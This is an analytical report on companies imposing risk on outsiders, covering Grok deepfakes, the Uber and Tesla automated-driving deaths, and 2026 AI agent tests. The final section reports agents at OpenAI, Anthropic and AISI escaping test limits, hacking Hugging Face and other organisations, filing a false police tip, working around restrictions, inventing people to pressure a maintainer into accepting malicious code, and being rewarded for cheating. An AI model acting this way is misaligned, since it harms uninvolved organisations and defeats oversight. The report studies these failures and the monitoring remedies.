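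A developer can offer sexual fiction to adults and still refuse to undress real people. Musk drew this distinction when he said that Grok's adult settings in the US allow nudity of "imaginary adult humans". The strong evidence that xAI wanted to attract users with sexual content therefore doesn't prove that the company wanted them to alter strangers' photographs.

Both companies gained users during the scandal. Average daily downloads of Grok from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than on the same days in December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. Musk boasted that Grok was reaching first place in one country's app store after another. News coverage may have brought in many of these people, and some may have wanted Grok for other things. The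 gains also can't show what anyone intended beforehand.

Vergnolle cites a March 2026 Le Monde article reporting that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. No court has ruled on that suspicion.

### Whether the users alone are responsible

X and xAI mainly blame the people who typed the requests. In early January, X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that the company immediately fixes any bug that lets "adversarial hacking" get past its rules.

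The companies told the Canadian commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate" and that they themselves had no duty to obtain consent from the people shown. They also said that users had evaded the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

Someone who requests a sexual picture of a classmate has wronged her, and the police should be able to prosecute him whatever tool he used. A company can't foresee every trick users might try, and nobody would normally sue the maker of a photo editor because a customer misused it at home.

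xAI received the photograph and the request, produced the new image on its own computers and published it from its own account, whereas the maker of an ordinary photo editor doesn't see the picture. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected the companies' argument for a similar reason. It held X and xAI accountable for what the tool produced because they had built it, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

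Many users didn't need any tricks, since @Grok had been publicly putting real people in bikinis for weeks before X announced a ban in mid-January. Users' morals can't have changed much between Christmas and New Year, so the increase after Musk's post suggests that people acted on the idea because it had become popular and Grok made it easy to carry out.

Suing or prosecuting users one at a time could not have kept up with the number of images. If each person had requested ten of the 1.8 million images, there would be 180,000 people to identify, many of them anonymous or abroad. xAI could refuse all their requests with a single change to its system. The change would also block some harmless pictures, including those of people who want to see themselves in swimwear, but these people would lose much less than the victims do without it.

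xAI has made some effort to pursue users. It reports suspected child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and in July 2026 it sued a user it accused of making them. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, writes that xAI's reports almost always lack key information. According to the centre, more than 90% of them are useless as a result. A company that wants the law to punish users has to give investigators enough information to find them.

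### Investigations of X and xAI

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was the first of the authorities in the table below to reach a conclusion. In June 2026 he found that both companies had broken privacy law by using people's images without valid consent, and that xAI had launched the tool without proper safeguards. He acknowledged that the companies had since added several layers of protection, but they had not shown that these worked.

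Dufresne asked the companies to suspend the tool until they had fixed it, but they refused. "I can’t force them to do it," he told Karadeglija in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). Canadian law doesn't let him issue fines or binding orders, which he said could discourage companies from complying. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) reports that the companies did agree to send him quarterly reports and independent audits until they resolve the problem. Jasmine Samra, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reads the decision as a warning that AI developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse of their products.

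| Authority | Subject | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Consent to the use of people's images | Found a violation in June 2026 |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok | Opened on 26 January, unresolved on 3 December |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | X's duties to protect people from illegal content | Opened on 12 January, still gathering evidence in October |
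| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Lawful use of Europeans' personal data | Opened in February |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Lawful use of personal data | Opened in February |
| French prosecutors | Possible crimes | Raided X's Paris offices and summoned Musk in February |

The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to identify and reduce serious risks. X must also produce a special risk assessment of Grok (Bellissens 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission has already fined X €120m, but for breaking transparency rules, and the US government has joined Musk's attempt to overturn that fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

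In its latest update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X. X corrected this fault, which had no direct link to the Grok reports. Ofcom had not issued even provisional findings against X, and promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18m or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

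Ofcom's powers over X don't cover everything Grok does. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act applies to X because users share content there. The law is harder to apply to a picture someone makes privately in Grok's own app, which had looser rules than X.

The Irish regulator is X's lead regulator for EU privacy law because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin (Chan (2026), *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*). Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists the duties at issue, which include building privacy protection into a product from the start and assessing the dangers of a risky use of personal data before it begins. If X never made such an assessment for Grok, the regulator could find a breach without counting the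 images or identifying each victim.

### Lawsuits and their possible cost

Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over sexual images that abusers made with Grok. According to the suit, the abusers used yearbook and homecoming photographs of one plaintiff. She could hardly have avoided the risk by being more careful online, because schools routinely take and publish such pictures.

In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, accusing it of misleading consumers about safety and deliberately weakening Grok's safeguards to attract users. Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". SpaceX's companies answered that the people responsible had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that the companies had acted promptly to tighten them. The states will have to prove what the companies intended, and internal records from the ten days after 28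 December could be important evidence.

SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460m in the papers for its stock-market listing, Clubic reports. That is about €256 for each of the 1.8 million images in the lower estimate. Most victims will never receive a share of it, because they would first have to discover the picture and then pay a lawyer. Any fines would go to governments.

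### The EU ban on nudification tools

An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban was added to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Consent must be explicit and specific. A separate clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35m or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

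The EU's ban on AI nudification apps also affects general tools like Grok. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against nudified images, such as ways to detect abuse, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. This requirement moves the duty to the developer and applies before anyone has been hurt. It also covers private use of an app, which rules for social networks can miss.

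The ban's definition is narrower than CCDH's, however. If Grok edits a photo of a woman to put her in an ordinary bikini, the result may show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Many of the images that caused the scandal could therefore fall outside the ban, even though the women in them never agreed to the edits. Regulators will also have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. That criticism is fair for the pictures @Grok posted in public, which X already had a duty to assess and reduce. It is less convincing for small websites that only undress people in pictures and are not part of a social network. The ban has had little visible effect on those sites so far. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported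 that nine of the ten most popular ones were still accessible in the EU.

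## Uber's and Tesla's automated driving on public roads

Pedestrians can't opt out of a road test. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. In April 2019 a Tesla running Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, as she stood beside a parked car in Florida. Both companies relied on the person in the driver's seat to catch the software's mistakes, but the person in the Uber was looking at a phone and the Tesla driver was reaching for one.

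### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph at night on a street with a 45 mph limit.

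The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The software then classified her repeatedly, but never as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
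| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used an object's type and earlier positions to predict where the object would go. But whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept starting again from a single position, which gives no direction of travel.

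Uber's software also had no built-in expectation that people would cross away from a crosswalk. It could have inferred from someone's movement that they were crossing, but only if it had kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely.

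### Why the car did not brake

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After that one second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

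Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. The car was about 22 metres away when the emergency began, and Uber also limited how abruptly the car could brake. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph under the looser limit Uber adopted later.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research,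 re-created the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority. When testing resumed nine months later, the two systems could run together. The conflict was a real engineering problem, but Uber could have solved it before sending the cars out.

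### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Such sudden maneuvers can also hurt people. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents, including 25 in which another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking.

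Suppose a fleet's software raises 1,000 emergency alarms and only one is for a real pedestrian. If the cars brake hard every time, they make 999 needless stops. If one in 500 of those leads to a minor rear-end collision, about two drivers end up with damaged cars. Waiting a second before braking may prevent both collisions, but the car would then be 19 metres closer to the pedestrian.

When a car brakes for a false alarm, its passengers and the drivers behind it bear most of the physical risk. The developer also suffers because the car looks unfinished. A missed hazard mainly harms whoever is in front of the car. A developer that tunes the software in response to complaints from people inside the car will therefore tend to accept too many missed hazards.

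Uber may have had another reason to want a smooth ride. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* discusses a report that staff were preparing a demonstration for the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and had been told to allow no more than one obvious mistake per ride. The NTSB recorded only the company's explanation about false alarms, so the link between the demonstration and the delay is unproven.

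Driving more slowly makes the trade-off easier. At 25 mph, a car travels 11 metres during a one-second delay instead of 19. When Uber resumed testing at that speed, it removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms.

### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. The company said the change let it run more test cars.

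The operator in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. That night, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records from a streaming service show that her phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

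The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. But it also cited decades of research showing that people are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail, which means that supervisors become less likely to notice the software's errors as it becomes more reliable.

Uber had evidence of this problem in its own fleet. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of Vasquez.

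Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving division, emailed the division's head, other executives and lawyers to warn that "cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage" (Fortune, 2018). According to the NTSB's figures, other vehicles had caused most of the impacts, but Miller's warning still reached people with the power to stop the tests. The email and the 18 phone cases make Uber look worse than a company that simply failed to check, although neither shows that an executive foresaw this particular death.

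### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She had taken over the decision because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with the company. She gave no legal reasons in her short letter.

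Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the judge that, with one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to take over instantly from a car that has given no warning.

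Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona testing programme. Because of the settlement, no jury compared the company's share of the blame with its employee's. Uber also went nine months without road testing anywhere, which gave it a financial reason to change.

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car. Cameras now sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person driving looked away for several seconds. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, accounted for the possibility that people might cross anywhere, and braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of an impact. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of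 impact and avoided Herzberg.

### The Tesla crash in Key Largo

Uber trained and paid its operators. Tesla sold Autopilot to the public and relied on its customers to supervise it.

George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek, the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. She died, and he was severely injured.

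According to Expert Institute, McGee had pressed the accelerator to exceed the speed limit, which disabled the cruise control's braking. This is the strongest fact in Tesla's favor, because a driver who overrides the braking has little reason to expect it to work. But Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

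The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, checked more strictly that they were paying attention, and given adequate warnings. Tesla had some notice of the danger. After a driver using Autopilot died in Florida in 2016, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers for better ways to detect inattentive drivers and alert them.

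Tesla's marketing could have affected how far drivers trusted the system. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) describes a 2016 video with the claim that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, thinks such evidence inflamed the jury even though nobody disputed McGee's negligence.

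### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $59m for Benavides Leon's parents and $70m for Angulo. Tesla's share of the $129m total is $42.57m. The jury also awarded $200m in punitive damages against Tesla and did not reduce them for McGee's share of the fault. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

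Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the car had no defect, that Tesla had given extensive warnings and that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. It also said the jury should not have heard statements by Elon Musk or evidence about accidents that Tesla considered too different from this one.

As a fallback, Tesla argued for lower damages. It said Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case, or at most three times Tesla's own share of the compensation. It also argued that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of that share, and that the jury's total compensation award of $129m should be no more than $69m. The table shows how some of these arguments would change the damages.

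| Outcome | Tesla's compensation ($m) | Punitive damages ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's compensation | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's compensation | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
| No punitive damages, and losses valued at $69m | 22.77 | 0 | 22.77 |

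Tesla refused to settle for $60m before the trial, according to Fortune (2025). Only the last two outcomes in the table would cost it less. But many similar cases had ended in dismissal or a settlement, so refusing may have seemed a reasonable risk.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August.

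In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies backed Tesla, urging the court not to make carmakers liable for leaving out features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, and that punishing it makes no sense when the jury mostly blamed the driver. But the jury's division of fault doesn't settle whether Tesla should be punished, because Tesla had years to decide how Autopilot should deal with drivers who look away, while McGee's mistake lasted a few seconds.

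### Waymo's crash record and the cost of delay

Automated driving may also protect people who never chose it. The best evidence comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues took the company's crashes from reports that federal regulators require and compared them with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same areas. They adjusted for injuries that people don't report to the police.

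Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer with suspected serious or fatal injuries. The count included crashes that other drivers caused, so Waymo could not improve its record by blaming them.

Waymo employs the study's researchers and supplied the mileage. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so the results don't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The study also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over the study's distance. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to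 show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on averages at all, because a fleet could reduce total injuries while moving some of the risk onto a vulnerable group. One reason to check for this is that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, where children may be crossing.

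Still, if the safety gains were close to those in the study, delay would do serious harm. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024. If driverless cars halved the risk of death and replaced 1% of driving, each year of delay would lead to about 200 more deaths. Nobody can identify those victims in advance, and they have no company to sue.

That is an argument for deploying safer cars, but it doesn't excuse how Uber tested. A second operator and Volvo's automatic emergency braking would have slowed the programme a little and protected people on the road during testing. The crash stopped Uber's road tests for nine months.

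### Who regulates driverless services

When Uber tested in Tempe, Arizona required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary. Uber needed no safety plan or permit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets federal safety standards for vehicles, but in 2019 it had none for automated driving and only invited developers to assess themselves. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended making those assessments mandatory and having experts review applications before a state allowed tests.

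Federal and state authorities in the US still divide the regulation of automated driving. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes, which lets outsiders check part of Waymo's record. The agency can also seek recalls. States decide which companies may operate. California requires a permit from its motor vehicle department and, for paid rides, another from its utilities commission, while Arizona relies much more on companies' own statements that they meet the rules.

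Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company, instead of the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. The Act would not have helped Vasquez, because her job was to supervise a car that Uber was still testing.

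## Agent tests that reached other organisations' systems

Uber needed real streets for at least some of its testing, whereas an AI developer can usually test software on its own computers without affecting outsiders. Yet in 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute went beyond their intended limits and acted on the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Most of the tests measured how well the agents could break into computers. The testers had good reasons to want that information, but outsiders bore part of the burden of getting it.

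### OpenAI's test without its usual safeguards

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Commercial chatbots refuse many requests for help with an attack, so a test of the finished product partly measures how often it refuses. OpenAI wanted to measure only the models' hacking ability, so it had "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards it uses in its products (OpenAI, 2026).

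During the tests, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on 41 of its servers, reached some internal data and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. It used them on much of its training and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already used hindsight to improve its monitoring when it made the estimate.

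The 898 exercises chosen included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the company found that agents stuck on these contributed substantially to the incident. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting answers by cheating. That reward signal was a poor proxy, like the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o, because it measured whether the model produced the answer but not how.

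### The warnings before the break-in

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the alarm to the agents but decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing. The leaders in charge of the repair did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

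The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover a day later that the agents were its own, and it announced its role on 21 July.

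OpenAI therefore did more than fail to look for a danger, because its staff knew that agents in training and testing were breaking the rules, and those who received the June alarm let the test continue. But the warnings concerned misbehaviour inside OpenAI's network and unauthorised internet use, and there is no public evidence that anyone foresaw an attack on another company. The case resembles Uber's, where managers had caught operators using their phones but kept the same system of supervision. Internal messages could show how much the on-call staff understood, and several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

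### What the response cost Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace stolen credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. Its staff worked round the clock, and it reported the attack to the police. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which passed a little of the work on to people further removed from OpenAI's test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no figure for any of this.

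Safeguards on commercial AI models made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the attack. It wanted a model to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the leading commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, which they ran on their own machines. OpenAI had removed such restrictions for the test in which Hugging Face was attacked.

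Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100m worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Because the request was for future protection, the amount is a poor guide to what the company had lost. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work, but did not mention any payment in its August statement.

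Hugging Face learned about weaknesses that a criminal could have used, and companies often pay for that kind of information. But a company that hires security testers chooses the date, sets limits and knows who is attacking. Hugging Face had none of those advantages and had to treat the intrusion as a crime.

### OpenAI's promises and what it left out

In August OpenAI admitted that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reward-based training. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alarm was real, so staff would have had to pause the activity if the rule had covered it. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

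The incident also imposed costs on OpenAI, which paused some training, moved staff to security work and put its largest planned training run on hold. Those delays may have cost more than Hugging Face's whole response, and they give OpenAI a financial reason to prevent a repeat, but none of that money went to Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes similar measures at Anthropic, but notes that neither company was stopping development.

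Forlini found that OpenAI's technical report left out the instructions researchers had given the agents. The report also contained no computer code, unlike Hugging Face's own account, and none of the agents' messages, although OpenAI quoted some of them in a blog post the same day. The missing instructions matter most for judging fault, because they would show whether OpenAI had told the agents to leave other companies' systems alone.

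Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page independent review. OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The review is good evidence about the attack, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June.

### Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, in one case taking credentials and reaching several hundred rows of a company's data. The earliest incidents happened in April.

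As at OpenAI, the models ran without the safeguards that come with the finished product. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in tests built by the same partner.

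Anthropic and Irregular did not know the models were connected to the internet, but either could have checked before starting. Anthropic accepts that testing every route to the internet and watching the runs live would have helped reveal the problem. This was a fairly clear failure to look for a foreseeable danger, since the test was safe only if the models were offline. In Anthropic's favour, it searched its records without waiting for a complaint and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search.

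### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of unintended actions, this time on ordinary websites. On 18 July it had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for information about unsolved murders, which the model filled in as if it might know something about a case.

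Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. If it had got through, detectives could have wasted time on it, and a grieving family might have heard of a new lead. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the final step. Anthropic said that in most of the cases it disclosed, Claude had worked around a restriction after failing to complete a task as given.

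Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police complained about being left uninformed for months. The company's earlier searches help to explain the delay. In July it looked at cybersecurity tests. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it checked recent tests of unreleased models for escapes and faulty barriers. That check would not have covered Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale and whose task required it to visit live websites.

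Anyone who sends a model to random web pages should expect some of them to have forms whose submissions people read. The tip looks like a result of carelessness, since there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic had been warned about this task.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. This restriction doesn't cover staff's everyday use of Claude, during which some of the incidents happened. The company also said it was changing its training and plans to report on its models' behaviour more often, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

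### A public body that made a similar choice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of its first security alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

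A decision-maker can push risk onto outsiders without making any money from it. AISI sells no models and had no rival to beat to market, but it wanted realistic results and avoided the work of building tighter internet controls for this kind of test. The maintainer had to catch the attack, despite gaining nothing directly from the exercise. Fines may work less well on a public body because taxpayers would pay them, so rules about how it tests matter more.

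AISI's choice is easier to defend than a company's, because the public benefits from AISI's findings and it published an account of its own mistakes. But it already used fine-grained internet controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

AISI knew that its agents were online but did not expect them to act against real people. They did so between 25 and 28 July, at least four days after OpenAI's announcement. The agents in that announcement had escaped from a closed test, so it was not a direct warning about AISI's set-up, but it did show what such agents might do once they were online. AISI was wrong to keep relying on its old judgment when there was new evidence against it.

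Anthropic discovered on 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked an outside organisation, but did not publish this until 30 July. Neither its statement nor AISI's report mentions a private warning in between. Telling other testers on 24 July might have prevented the attempt on the software project.

### Whether such tests have to put outsiders at risk

Developers need to know what a model can do before they release it. If they test only a version that refuses dangerous requests, they may not learn its real abilities until a criminal gets past the refusals. A test that goes wrong could harm outsiders much less than releasing a dangerous model by mistake.

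But a test's value doesn't justify running it without a monitor if the monitor would cost less than the harm it would prevent. The same reasoning applies to the precaution in the invented release.

Testers switch off refusals because they can lower a model's score when the aim is to measure its abilities. That doesn't explain why OpenAI left its monitors off, since a monitor that alerts a person doesn't affect the score until someone has a reason to step in. After July, Anthropic introduced a check that blocks an agent's attempts to probe or escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a check can raise false alarms and interrupt useful tests, but these problems affect the tester, not other organisations.

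Testers can also build isolated copies of the services an agent might want. AISI could have supplied the tools its agents needed in advance, and employees could have played the software maintainers. The agent's attempt to deceive them would then have been a useful test result, and nobody outside would have been harmed. Copies take work to build, and a model that recognises one may behave differently than it would on the real internet. The copies also protect outsiders only if the isolation holds, and it failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

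Telling a model that it is not in a simulation is not enough by itself to prevent offensive actions. In September, Anthropic described altering the record of one incident to make it clearer to the model that the setting was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that they were more likely to cause real harm.

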